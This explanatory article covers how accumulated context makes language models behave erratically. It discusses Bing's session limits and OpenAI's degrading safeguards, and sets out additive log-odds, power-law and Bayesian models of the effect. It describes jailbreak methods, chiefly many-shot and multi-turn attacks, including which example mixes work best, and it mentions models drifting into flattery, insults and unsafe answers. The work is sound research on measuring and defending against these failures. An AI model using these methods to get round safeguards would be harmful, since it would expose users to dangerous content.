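# How accumulated conversational context lowers the threshold for erratic behavior in language models

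## How a chatbot reads a conversation

A large language model is a program that predicts how a stretch of text continues. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on models that their developers have trained further to hold a dialogue. A chatbot's answer depends on the earlier conversation as well as the latest message. Dialogue requires this, because a question such as "and the second one?" means nothing without the question before it. But the same dependence can cause a model that handles a request well at the start of a conversation to handle it badly, or strangely, after many exchanges. Two of the companies that run these systems have publicly acknowledged this problem.

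In February 2023 Microsoft opened a chat feature in its search engine Bing to a limited group of testers. After a week, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* (2023) that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, and that users could provoke it into replies outside its intended tone. Microsoft suggested that this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes took on the user's tone. In *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* (2023), the company limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and one reply as a turn, and had them clear the conversation after each session.

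A chatbot can become confused because a conversation contains many questions, or it can pick up a tone from what the conversation says. A cap of 5 turns limits both effects, so Microsoft could not tell from it which one was causing the trouble. The company then raised the limit in steps. By the time Windows Central published *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*, the limit had reached the session length at which the trouble first appeared.

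On August 26, 2025, after people in acute crisis had turned to ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." OpenAI gave the example that ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. It gave no figures for how often this happened or how long a conversation had to be before it did.

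In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a new test set of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail on them, and estimated that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which OpenAI published in May 2026, covers a different failure, in which a request looks innocent by itself and only the earlier messages show that it is dangerous. It reports that safe responses within long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI left out the starting rates, so these percentages don't show how often the models still fail.

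OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and stated in *Safety overview* (2026) that it resists attempts to get around its safeguards much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, including over "longer trajectories", meaning longer runs of messages and actions. The company is also adopting a remedy similar to Microsoft's for one kind of conversation. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the user appears to be fixating on violence, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

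### Tokens, the context window and the transcript

Before a model can process text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. *Context Windows Aren't Memory*, a newsletter explainer, puts a token at roughly one word, or three to four characters. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the reply one token at a time.

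The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can process at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, separate from the huge body of text the model was trained on. Claude's largest windows now hold up to 1 million tokens, according to Anthropic, which is about the length of *War and Peace*. Each message and reply adds to the total, and earlier turns normally stay in the window in full. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest text when space runs out, so a very long conversation can push an instruction from the first message out of the window without the user noticing.

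A user sees only part of the text in the context window. The system prompt, in which the company running the chatbot tells the model how to behave, comes before the first message. In a sample session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, Anthropic shows a system prompt of 4,200 tokens, followed by 680 tokens of notes that the model wrote in earlier sessions. A chatbot can appear to remember last week's conversation because the software pastes notes like these into the new one as text.

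The messages follow the system prompt, each labeled as the user's or the assistant's. Anthropic trains its models on these alternating turns, and the model generates the assistant's next message from the text before it, so a chat is a single document with speaker labels. The context is everything in that document before the next reply: the instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. The cue is the last input before the behavior of interest, such as a single request or remark.

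### Why any "state" is a function of the text

A model stores what it learned in training in its weights, a very large set of numbers. These stay fixed during a chat, whatever the user types. A company may later train a new version on old conversations, but the model answers the fortieth message with the same weights it used for the first.

The model keeps no private record of the conversation either. Programmers reach Claude through an interface that is stateless by default, which means, as Anthropic explains to them, that they must send the full history with every request. At turn 40 the model receives the 39 earlier turns again, together with the new message. If θ stands for the weights and x₁, …, xₙ for the tokens in the context, the model computes

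p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ ; θ),

the probability of each possible next token given those tokens and those weights. The expression has no further term for a mood or a level of fatigue left over from turn 39.

The software stores some intermediate results in a KV cache to avoid computing everything again for each token. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who wrote about model designs in September 2026, describes the cache as a store of results for previous tokens that the model reuses at each step. Deleting the cache and running the whole transcript through the model again would produce the same values, apart from tiny rounding differences.

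People sometimes describe a model after a long conversation as worn down or wound up. Whatever they are describing must be something the model computes from the transcript, which makes it far easier to test than its counterpart in people. An experimenter can copy a conversation, delete turn 12, and run the final message again. Anthropic's *Messages examples* states that earlier assistant turns need not have come from the model, so the experimenter can also invent them. Given the same text and the same weights, the probabilities are the same whether the conversation took place or somebody wrote it.

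This applies to a model on its own, but a consumer product includes other systems. OpenAI runs classifiers, separate programs that check replies and block some of them, and has also rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. If ChatGPT's manner changes suddenly in the middle of a conversation, it may only be because a different model is now writing the replies. A user's account of a chatbot starting to behave strangely is therefore weaker evidence than a test on one fixed model with a known transcript.

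The news magazine The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra is a "looped" model, which passes each token through the same layers more than once. Raschka thinks this highly likely, though OpenAI has not confirmed it. The looping happens within the processing of each token. As *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out, it passes no hidden state from one token position to another beyond what ordinary models pass, so there is no additional store in which a conversation could build up. This differs from a recurrent neural network, an older design that works through a text one token at a time and carries a running internal summary forward.

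### Attention and activations

Nearly all current chatbots use a design called the transformer. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of processing blocks. Raschka describes one small recent model with 22 blocks. Within each block, a step called attention moves information between tokens. In "she put the vase on the shelf because it was fragile", attention can add information from "vase" to the vector for "it".

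For each token the model computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query represents roughly what the token is looking for, the key what it has to offer to others, and the value the information it passes on. The weight that token i gives to an earlier token j is

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d),

where q and k are the query and the key, d is the number of entries in each, and the sum runs over all tokens up to and including i. A close match between query and key gives a large weight. The weights for each token add up to one, and the model uses them to take a weighted average of the values. A remark in turn 3 can thus act directly on a word that the model produces in turn 60. Nothing in the formula makes an old token count for less because it is old, although most models add information about position that can have this effect.

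The vectors that each block outputs are the model's activations. Each vector typically has thousands of entries, so it marks a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and researchers have found that some concepts and traits vary along particular directions in that space. To find a direction for flattery, for example, a researcher averages the activations for replies that flatter, does the same for replies that do not, and subtracts one average from the other. Projecting a new reply's activations onto this direction gives a number that the researcher can track from turn to turn. This number might correlate with flattery even if the direction does not cause it, so the researcher also adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running and checks whether the replies become more flattering.

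### Safety training and learning from context

A model that has learned only to predict text may continue a dangerous question with a dangerous answer. Developers therefore train it further, on example answers and graded attempts, to refuse certain requests. A refusal can still include some help. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give a partial or high-level answer where the details could be unsafe. This training changes the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, and its effects act through the same computation over the whole context. Those effects may not be equally strong in every context.

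Jailbreaks exploit that gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines them as adversarial prompts designed to get around refusal training and obtain harmful help. Some fill a single long input with examples of an assistant complying, and others use a series of messages. The character an assistant presents can also shift over a conversation when nobody is attacking it.

In-context learning is a model's adaptation to patterns in its context without any change to its weights. A model given five English words, each followed by its French equivalent, and then a sixth English word will supply the French without being asked to translate. Models also adapt to patterns of behavior, so a transcript in which the assistant has been curt for twenty turns makes a curt twenty-first reply more likely. The borrowed tone that Microsoft noticed in Bing is consistent with in-context learning, but the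 company published no test of that explanation.

### What counts as erratic behavior

Erratic behavior is an abrupt departure from how a model normally responds to the same cue. The departure may be harmful, bizarre or merely inconsistent. A model that gives dangerous instructions every time it is asked is harmful but not erratic. When Bing merely repeated itself, its behavior was erratic and did little harm. The failure in OpenAI's hotline example is both erratic and harmful.

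A departure can also be what the developer wants. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes tests built from conversations in which the whole exchange reveals a harmful intent, though typically no single message does. A model that declines an ordinary-looking request at the end of such a conversation is responding sensibly to what came before. A change in the reply is therefore erratic only if the earlier turns give no good reason for it, and people will not always agree on what a good reason is. When clinicians judged ChatGPT's replies in mental health conversations for OpenAI, they agreed with one another in 71 to 77% of cases.

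Chance is another complication, because the software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same transcript can produce different replies. Suppose a model refuses a certain request in 95 out of 100 fresh chats. If it complies once at turn 60 of a long conversation, this is weak evidence that the conversation changed anything, since it also complies in about one fresh chat in twenty. An example from social media is even weaker evidence, because people post the strangest replies they got. An experimenter would instead generate the reply at turn 60 a hundred times from the same transcript. If the history had no effect, the model would comply about 5 times, and almost never more than 12. If it complies 40 times, the history has changed the probabilities.

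## What it means for context to lower a threshold

Psychologists measure perceptual thresholds with graded stimuli. In one kind of test, people look at faces that grow more fearful in small steps and report whether each one looks afraid. The share of "afraid" answers, plotted against the step, forms an S-shaped curve. *Functional connectivity between the amygdala and prefrontal cortex* defines the threshold as the midpoint of this curve and the sensitivity as its steepness. *Context Memory Discrimination and Recognition in Humans*, which used pictures ranging from a living room to an office, calls the 50% point a "tipping" point between the two.

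A language model can have the same kind of curve. The horizontal axis is the strength of the cue, such as how harshly a user criticizes an answer. The vertical axis is the share of replies that show the behavior being studied, such as insulting the user. The threshold is the cue strength above which an insult is more likely than the normal reply. If a long conversation lowers the threshold, the midpoint of the curve moves to the left. But a conversation can also change a model's behavior in several other ways, and a screenshot of one insult doesn't show which change happened.

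### Five changes that look alike

Drift is a gradual change in average behavior. To detect drift toward hostility, an experimenter would score each reply for hostility and check whether the average rises over ordinary turns in which the user doesn't criticize anything. Hostility could increase this way for a hundred turns without the model ever producing an insult.

Context lowers a threshold when it allows a smaller cue to trigger erratic behavior. For example, a model might insult the user only after a page of abuse in a fresh chat, but after a long quarrel it might do so when the user points out a typo. To show this, the experimenter has to try criticisms of several strengths, with and without the quarrel, and find the strength at which the model insults the user more than half the time in each case.

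Greater sensitivity means that the same increase in a cue has a larger effect. Suppose that going from mild to harsh criticism triples the odds that the model insults the user in a fresh chat, but multiplies them by ten after a quarrel. The quarrel has made the model more sensitive to criticism, whether or not it has also changed the threshold.

Persistence means that the behavior continues after the cue is gone, though a remark that the user has taken back is still in the transcript. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a scripted user insist on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and then tell the model to ignore the earlier pressure. Shnaidman measured persistence as the probability the model then assigned to the wrong answer, minus the probability it assigned to that answer in a clean chat. The difference averaged 0.303 over seven open models and two sets of questions.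 In five cases with a large effect, deleting all the pressure turns reduced it to 0.001. Deletion has to work if the system computes each reply from the text alone and the model's own replies to the pressure are also deleted.

Carryover, the effect of earlier behavior on the chance of the same behavior in the next turn, is easy to overestimate. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez et al., 2026) tested three open models on series of questions. On one set of sensitive requests, the models refused 90% of the time right after a refusal and 33% of the time right after any other reply. However, the researchers had placed similar requests next to each other, so a model may have refused twice in a row only because the two requests were similar. The pattern weakened when they shuffled the topics, which is consistent with both carryover and the similarity of neighboring requests.

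Noise means that replies vary more from one run of the same transcript to the next. The average may hardly change. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) raised the temperature of two Llama 2 models, which evens out the probabilities from which the software draws each token. The average share of harmful replies stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but many requests drew harmful replies less often, while others that had almost never drawn one began to do so occasionally.

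### The additive model

The simplest model of a lower threshold is a sum:

log-odds = baseline + history + cue

The log-odds of a behavior is the natural logarithm of its odds, which are the probability that it occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't. A log-odds of L corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), so zero means 50%, and each added unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The baseline is the log-odds in a fresh chat with no cue, the history term is what the earlier turns add, and the cue term is what the last message adds.

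If the baseline log-odds of the behavior are −6, its probability is 0.25%. A cue that adds 2 raises the log-odds to −4 and the probability to 1.8%, so the user will probably never see the behavior. If earlier turns add 5, the log-odds are −1 without any cue, a probability of 27%, and the same cue raises them to +1, or 73%. A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of zero, so the earlier turns have reduced the cue needed to reach it from 6 to 1.

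The model is equally sensitive to the cue in both cases, although to a user it looks more sensitive in the second. The cue term is 2 in both, which multiplies the odds by 7.4. But the cue raised the probability by less than 2 percentage points in the fresh chat and by 46 points after the history, because the curve is nearly flat at very low probabilities and steepest at 50%. The history had moved the model from the flat part to the steep part.

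A real change in sensitivity needs a further term:

log-odds = baseline + history + cue + k × history × cue

If k is zero, the cue adds the same amount after any history. Otherwise the history and the cue interact, so the effect of each depends on the other. The table compares four versions of the example. In the third row, the history adds nothing by itself but doubles the effect of the cue. In the last row, the temperature has doubled, which halves the log-odds because the behavior depends on a single choice between two tokens.

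| | No cue | Cue worth 2 | Cue needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh chat | 0.25% | 1.8% | 6 |
| History adds 5 | 27% | 73% | 1 |
| History doubles the effect of the cue | 0.25% | 12% | 3 |
| Temperature doubles | 4.7% | 12% | 6 |

An experimenter who tested only the cue worth 2 couldn't tell greater sensitivity from noise, because both give 12%. Experiments on people face a similar ambiguity. According to *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function*, a researcher can model a change in sensitivity as a change in either how strongly the stimulus drives the internal signal or the noise around that signal. Here the no-cue column distinguishes the two, because noise makes a rare behavior more common even when nobody provokes it. The table also shows that greater sensitivity can lower a threshold without shifting the baseline. More than one mechanism can therefore lower a threshold, and identifying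 which is at work requires testing at least the no-cue condition and two or three cue strengths.

### Why the scale matters

Whether two causes interact depends on the scale used to measure their effect. *Non-significant p-values*, a statistics guide, explains that a model with no interaction in log-odds will still show one when its results are converted to probabilities. The same problem arises in research on human belief. People are more likely to judge a statement true if they have seen it before, and the effect usually looks largest for statements they are unsure about. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, reanalyzed two earlier experiments and found that repetition could be shifting every statement by the same amount on a probit scale, which resembles log-odds. If so, the uncertain statements moved most in percentage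 points because they started near the middle of the probability range.

Log-odds is a natural choice for language models, at least when the behavior depends on one token, because the model gives each token a score and the log-odds between two tokens is the difference between their scores. For a reply of several hundred words, the choice is more of a convention, though there is some evidence that it is useful. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) fitted an additive model of this kind to small open models, but it combined examples in the context with direct changes to the activations, not a conversation history with a user's remark.

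Some interactions don't depend on the scale. If a cue makes a behavior more likely after one history and less likely after another, no change of scale can make its effect constant, so the additive model is wrong in such cases. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* explains this for genes and environments. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reports such a reversal in games between AI agents. Sending Google's Gemma model one standard message instead of another changed its behavior by 11.9 points in one direction after one history, and by 24.3 points in the opposite direction after a different one.

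### The experiment the claim requires

To test whether context lowers a threshold, an experimenter has to send the same last message after different histories. These must include at least a fresh chat, the history suspected of lowering the threshold, and a neutral history of the same length. The experimenter also has to test each one at several cue strengths, including no cue.

Asking a question in a fresh chat shows how much of the behavior occurs without the earlier conversation. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) describes therapy-style interviews with chatbots, in which researchers counted recurring themes of distress and conflict. After a change of topic, chatbots that received the next question with no transcript produced 75.2% as many of these themes as chatbots with the full history. Without this comparison, a reader might have attributed all of these themes to the earlier conversation.

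The neutral history separates the effect of a conversation's content from the effect of its length. In Shnaidman's experiment, neutral conversations changed the probability of the wrong answer by only −0.007, so length did not explain the persistence. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent the same request in a fresh chat, after a harmless question on the same topic, after a larger version that the model had refused, and after an unrelated request that it had refused. Comparing these conditions can distinguish the effect of an earlier refusal from the effect of any earlier exchange.

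The history can come from a real conversation or from the experimenter. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) wrote fake assistant replies that accepted or refused an earlier copy of a cybersecurity request, and gave the same replies to eight models. With forged replies, every model reads the same history. Real replies are closer to what users encounter, but they differ from model to model, so a difference in the final answer may come from a difference in the history. Neither Jordan nor Yang and colleagues varied the strength of the last request in steps, so their experiments can show that history changes the chance of a given reply but can't locate a threshold.

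*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes conversations containing weak, medium or strong signs of a mental health problem, either close together or scattered, with the model's reply always scored at turn 21. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) varied the amount of history instead. It tested favoritism among AI agents after 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20 rounds of interaction and found that the effect of history rose steadily. A steady rise across five amounts of history is much less likely to come from one odd transcript than a difference between two amounts is.

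Other controls test parts of the history separately. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) describes moving the same cues into the last user message to separate the effect of a cue's content from that of its position, since text near the end may have more influence wherever it came from. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports an experiment that neutralized the model's own earlier replies and then restored the original length. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) includes a control that restates the model's previous answer without any argument against it, which shows how much a reminder alone changes the next answer.

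Measuring rare behaviors takes many runs. If a behavior has a probability of 0.25%, a hundred runs will produce no examples about 78% of the time, and the log-odds of an observed rate of zero is not finite. With open models, the experimenter can avoid this problem by reading the probabilities of the possible answers directly, as Shnaidman did. Experimenters testing a closed chatbot usually have to choose between thousands of runs and a cue strong enough to make the behavior common enough to measure.

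### What can pass for an effect of history

In many tests of multi-turn jailbreaks, an attacker, often another model, reads each reply before writing the next message. *MT-JailBench* (2026) lists the factors that such a test combines: the choice of message, the use of earlier replies, the decisions to retry or change direction, and the number of attempts allowed. If more of these attacks succeed at turn 10 than at turn 1, the model may have become easier to persuade, or the attacker may have found a better request. To distinguish these, the experimenter can send the last message from a successful attack in a fresh chat. If it works there too, the earlier turns helped the attacker find the message but did not make the model easier to persuade.

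That check fails when the last message makes no sense alone, as with "which would you choose?" after ten turns about a budget and bad knees. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, looked for details such as budgets, times and corrections in 670 commercial conversations and 7,463 from a public collection. In 50.3% of the first group and 44.8% of the second, the user had mentioned such a detail earlier and left it out of the final message. An experimenter can rewrite the last message so that it stands alone, but the result is then less informative about how people actually talk.

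Repeated attempts can make a model seem more likely to comply deeper into a conversation, even when its chance of complying on each try hasn't changed. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At 1% per try, this is 18% after 20 tries and about 60% after 90. A graph of "conversations in which the model had complied by turn K" will therefore rise even if the model is no more likely to comply at turn 90 than at turn 1. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed this effect of repetition without any conversation. Llama 2, an older open model, refused all 50 harmful requests when they asked once. They then sent each request 100 times in its original wording, and an AI judge found at least one harmful answer for half of them. To test fairly for an effect of depth, researchers can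 compare a 20-turn conversation with 20 fresh chats, or use the success rate at turn 20 alone.

The judge is often a language model too, and it makes mistakes. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its chosen group of judges passed 16.4% of hazardous replies as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as hazardous. With these error rates, a true hazard rate of 2% would be measured as 39%, and a true rate of 10% as 42%, so a fivefold increase would barely change the measured rate.

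Judge errors that differ between conditions are worse, since they can make an effect appear where there is none. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. It reports failure rates of 60% and 46% because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. A long history may well make replies longer or odder, and so change the judge's errors along with the model's behavior. The problem grows if one flagged reply among many counts as a success, a common rule that *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) criticizes. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe replies will flag at least one of 50 safe replies about 64% of the time.

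Jordan used two judges from companies other than the tested model's maker and showed them only the last request and the reply, so the history could not influence them directly. Yang and colleagues separately counted replies blocked by a company's own filter, since those cases don't show what the model would have written.

### Hard cases

A user asks how to open a lock without a key, and the model declines. Ten turns later the user mentions being locked out of the garden shed, asks again and gets an answer. In the additive model this is a positive history term, and the threshold for helping has fallen. The change isn't erratic, because the conversation now contains a good reason for it. An experimenter can test whether that reason caused the change by putting it and the request into one message in a fresh chat. If the model helps just as often, the long conversation added only information.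 If it helps only after thirty turns of friendly talk, or helps equally often when a remark about the weather replaces the shed, something else lowered the threshold. The user may be lying about the shed, but believing a plausible lie is a different mistake from behaving erratically.

Role-play shows that a large change in behavior isn't necessarily a fault. Suppose the user and the model agree that the model will play a bad-tempered innkeeper, and it then answers nearly every complaint about the soup with an insult. The history has a very large effect on the replies, but it is the effect the user asked for. If the user then ends the game, asks about a tax form and still gets insulted, the behavior is erratic because the reason for it is gone. Dangerous instructions in the innkeeper's voice are a fault even during the game, because the agreement justifies only the voice. A judge who sees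 only the last message and the reply can't make these distinctions. It is better to have one judge label the behavior without the history, and another then decide whether the history justifies it.

A model can also become stricter after it refuses something. The history term for compliance is then negative, which raises the threshold for complying or, equivalently, lowers the threshold for refusing. A claim about "the threshold" is therefore unclear unless the behavior is specified. A model that has just refused a dangerous task is consistent if it then refuses one step of that task, but it would be erratic if the earlier refusal led it to refuse a harmless question.

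The cause of a change in behavior is also easy to misidentify. Jordan asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for critical opinions about types of institutions. The model complied 24.7% of the time in a fresh chat, but only 1.7% of the time after receiving a more extreme version of the request, which models nearly always refused. The refusal may not explain the drop, because compliance fell to 0.7% when the earlier message was instead a harmless factual question on the same topic.

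## Many examples in one context

The simplest way to make the additive model's history term large is to fill the context with examples of one behavior. A many-shot jailbreak does this in a single long input. It contains an invented dialogue in which an assistant keeps complying with requests it should refuse, and it ends with a new request. Researchers can also keep that last request fixed and change only the number of examples to measure how the response to one cue depends on the amount of history before it.

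*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested the method with dangerous or deceptive requests, yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and harmless questions that the assistant in the examples answered with insults. On Anthropic's Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect on the dangerous and deceptive requests, but 256 consistently produced harmful replies. The share of harmful replies was still rising at the longest inputs, of nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough for the method to work on all the models compared: Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

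### The power law

Anil and colleagues also read off the probability that the model gave to a particular harmful reply, which can rise a great deal before anyone sees such a reply. Its average followed a power law:

−E[log P] = C n^(−α) + K

P is the probability of the harmful reply, n is the number of examples, and E is the average over many requests and selections of examples. The left side is zero if the reply is certain and grows as the reply becomes less likely. C sets the height of the curve, which starts at C + K with one example. The exponent α sets how fast the curve falls as n grows. K is the level the curve approaches but never goes below.

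Suppose the reply is a single "yes", with C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0. With one example the left side is 8, so a typical probability is e^(−8), or 0.03%. Each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the left side, so the probability is 1.8% with 4 examples, 14% with 16, 37% with 64 and 61% with 256. The probability rises smoothly, but a tester who tried only 4 and 256 examples would report that the method fails with 4 and works with 256. The contrast on Claude 2.0 could therefore reflect a smooth change. For replies longer than a word, P is the probability of one exact wording, which is always low, so the formula tracks how fast a model is learning the behavior but doesn't give the rate of harmful replies.

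Ordinary in-context learning follows the same kind of curve. Anil and colleagues found power laws on six tasks unrelated to harm, including trivia, logic and common-sense questions. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a summary for general readers, says the pattern appears to be a general property of in-context learning. This is only suggestive evidence of a shared mechanism, because different processes can produce curves of the same shape. If the mechanism is shared, removing it would also make the model worse at learning from legitimate examples.

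Among the different sizes of Claude 2.0 that Anthropic trained, larger models tended to have larger exponents, meaning they learned faster from the examples. Even a small increase in the exponent can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. In the example above, reaching a probability of 37% takes 64 examples if α is 0.5, but only 16 if α is 0.75.

The examples also had to be varied for the attack to work when the last request was on a different topic. When the request involved deception and all the examples involved discrimination, the attack failed. When the examples came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as when they matched the request. Anil and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the other categories they tried. A model given examples of one kind may learn something narrow about that kind of request, while a varied set may suggest an assistant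 that complies with anything.

### Tests on later models

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) found the power law again in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model Meta released in 2024. Panickssery had also worked on the original paper, so the replication isn't fully independent. Two AI judges rated the replies to 100 requests in each condition. The table gives the share of replies they called inappropriate, with a range where they differed.

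| Behavior | No examples | 4 examples | 48 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | 2% | 42% | 96–97% |
| Harmful questions, first set | 5–8% | 4–7% | 44–46% |
| Harmful questions, second set | 1% | 6–7% | 29% |

Four examples were nearly enough to make insults as likely as polite answers, but they hardly changed the replies to harmful questions. Even after 48 examples, the model still refused most of those questions. The number of examples needed therefore depends on the behavior as well as the model, and a single figure for a model would be misleading. Training can also change this number. Extra fine-tuning that included many-shot attacks almost eliminated the effect in this model, although similar training in the tests by Anil and colleagues had only raised the number of examples needed.

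Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, got results that fit the power law much less well. They tested versions of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. As the inputs grew, the success rate typically rose, fell and rose again. Examples with harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and mixing topics gave no consistent advantage. Kim and colleagues suggest that their finding on topics may differ from that of Anil and colleagues because they took their examples from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues had a model write new examples.

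Kim and colleagues' main tests also opened with an instruction to misbehave, which matters more for interpreting the results. The instruction pushed the model toward compliance along with the examples, so a long input might have worked by weakening the model's refusals rather than by teaching it a pattern. When an ordinary instruction was used instead, the models mostly resisted. Kim and colleagues also tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that Meta had not yet trained to hold a dialogue. Harmful examples affected it more than harmless ones, as in-context learning predicts. These results show that long inputs can do damage in more than one way, but they don't rule out the learning that the power law describes.

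### Examples as evidence

One possible explanation for why examples add up treats the model as if it were working out what kind of assistant the text portrays. In this account, each example changes the estimate according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) used this idea to predict when a behavior that training had suppressed would return as examples accumulated. Bigelow and colleagues extended the idea to cover direct changes to a model's activations.

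Let c be the hypothesis that the assistant in the text has a certain persona, such as a psychopathic one, and let c′ be the hypothesis that it doesn't. If x is the text so far, Bayes' rule in logarithms is

log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The left side is the log-odds of the persona after the model has processed the text. The first term on the right, b, is the prior log-odds, which training fixes before the model sees any examples in the context. It is strongly negative for a persona that training has suppressed. The last term is the evidence, which measures how much more likely the text is with the persona than without it.

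To calculate the evidence, Bigelow and colleagues assume that a hypothesis loses a fixed amount of support for every example that contradicts it. In their experiments, all N examples match the persona, so they all contradict c′ and none contradicts c. The evidence should therefore grow in proportion to N.

Real models learn more slowly than that, as the power law shows. Bigelow and colleagues therefore let the nth example contribute A n^(−α), where A is a constant and α is between 0 and 1, so that each new example counts for less than the one before. Adding up the contributions from the first example to the Nth gives approximately

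A N^(1−α) / (1 − α) = γ N^(1−α)

where γ is shorthand for A / (1 − α). If α is 0.5, a hundred examples provide ten times as much evidence as one. Bayes' rule doesn't require this discount. Bigelow and colleagues added it because earlier experiments had found it, so their account uses the slowdown without explaining it.

The last ingredient is steering, which means adding a multiple m of an activation direction while the model is running. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the log-odds of the persona depend linearly on the activations. Moving the activations a distance m along the persona's direction then adds a fixed amount, a m, whatever the text contains. A change that is the same for every text acts like a change in the prior. The full model is

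log-odds = a m + b + γ N^(1−α)

The persona becomes more likely than its absence when the log-odds pass zero, so setting them to zero and solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds without steering are −6 + √N, which reach zero at N* = 36. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds raises the starting point to −4 and lowers N* to 16. Adding another 2 would lower N* to 4. Steering that instead subtracts 2 from the original log-odds would raise N* from 36 to 64.

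| Examples | No push | Push worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 12% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% |

Like the cue in the additive model, the push has the most effect near 50%, where it adds 38 percentage points, and has less effect again once the model has adopted the persona. Each example contributes slightly less than the one before it. The formula contains no tipping mechanism, and the change looks abrupt only because of the conversion to probabilities.

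The belief model uses the power law's exponent, but the two formulas give different curves. With the values above and no push, −log P is 5.0 after one example, 4.0 after four, 2.1 after 16 and 0.13 after 64. Under a power law with K = 0, it would shrink by the same factor each time the number of examples quadrupled. The formulas can't both be exact, although they may be hard to tell apart over a short range. The belief model has the advantage of also giving a value for no examples, where the power law is undefined.

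### How well the belief model fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. The persona's answer was "yes" to half and "no" to the rest, so a model couldn't match it by always agreeing. Before each test question, the prompt included between 0 and 128 example questions with the persona's answers. Because every answer was a single word, the researchers could read its probability directly.

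For each model and persona, they fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α to 725 averages, one for each combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths. They then tested predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and actual values across the five personas was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for crossover points. Qwen-2.5-7B and Google's Gemma-2-9B gave similar results, except that the correlation for Qwen's crossover points was 0.91. These three models are small, with 7 to 9 billion weights. The fit was also good for a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. This agrees with the finding that larger models learn faster from context.

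The model reproduces hundreds of measurements with four numbers, which strongly supports the additive form in this setting. However, the test was fairly easy because the researchers left out only a few neighboring steering strengths at a time, and the model mostly had to interpolate between strengths it had already been fitted to. It didn't have to predict the effect of 128 examples from the effects of the first 20. The high correlation for crossover points shows that the model ranks and spaces them well, but the correlation would be just as high if every prediction were too high by the same percentage.

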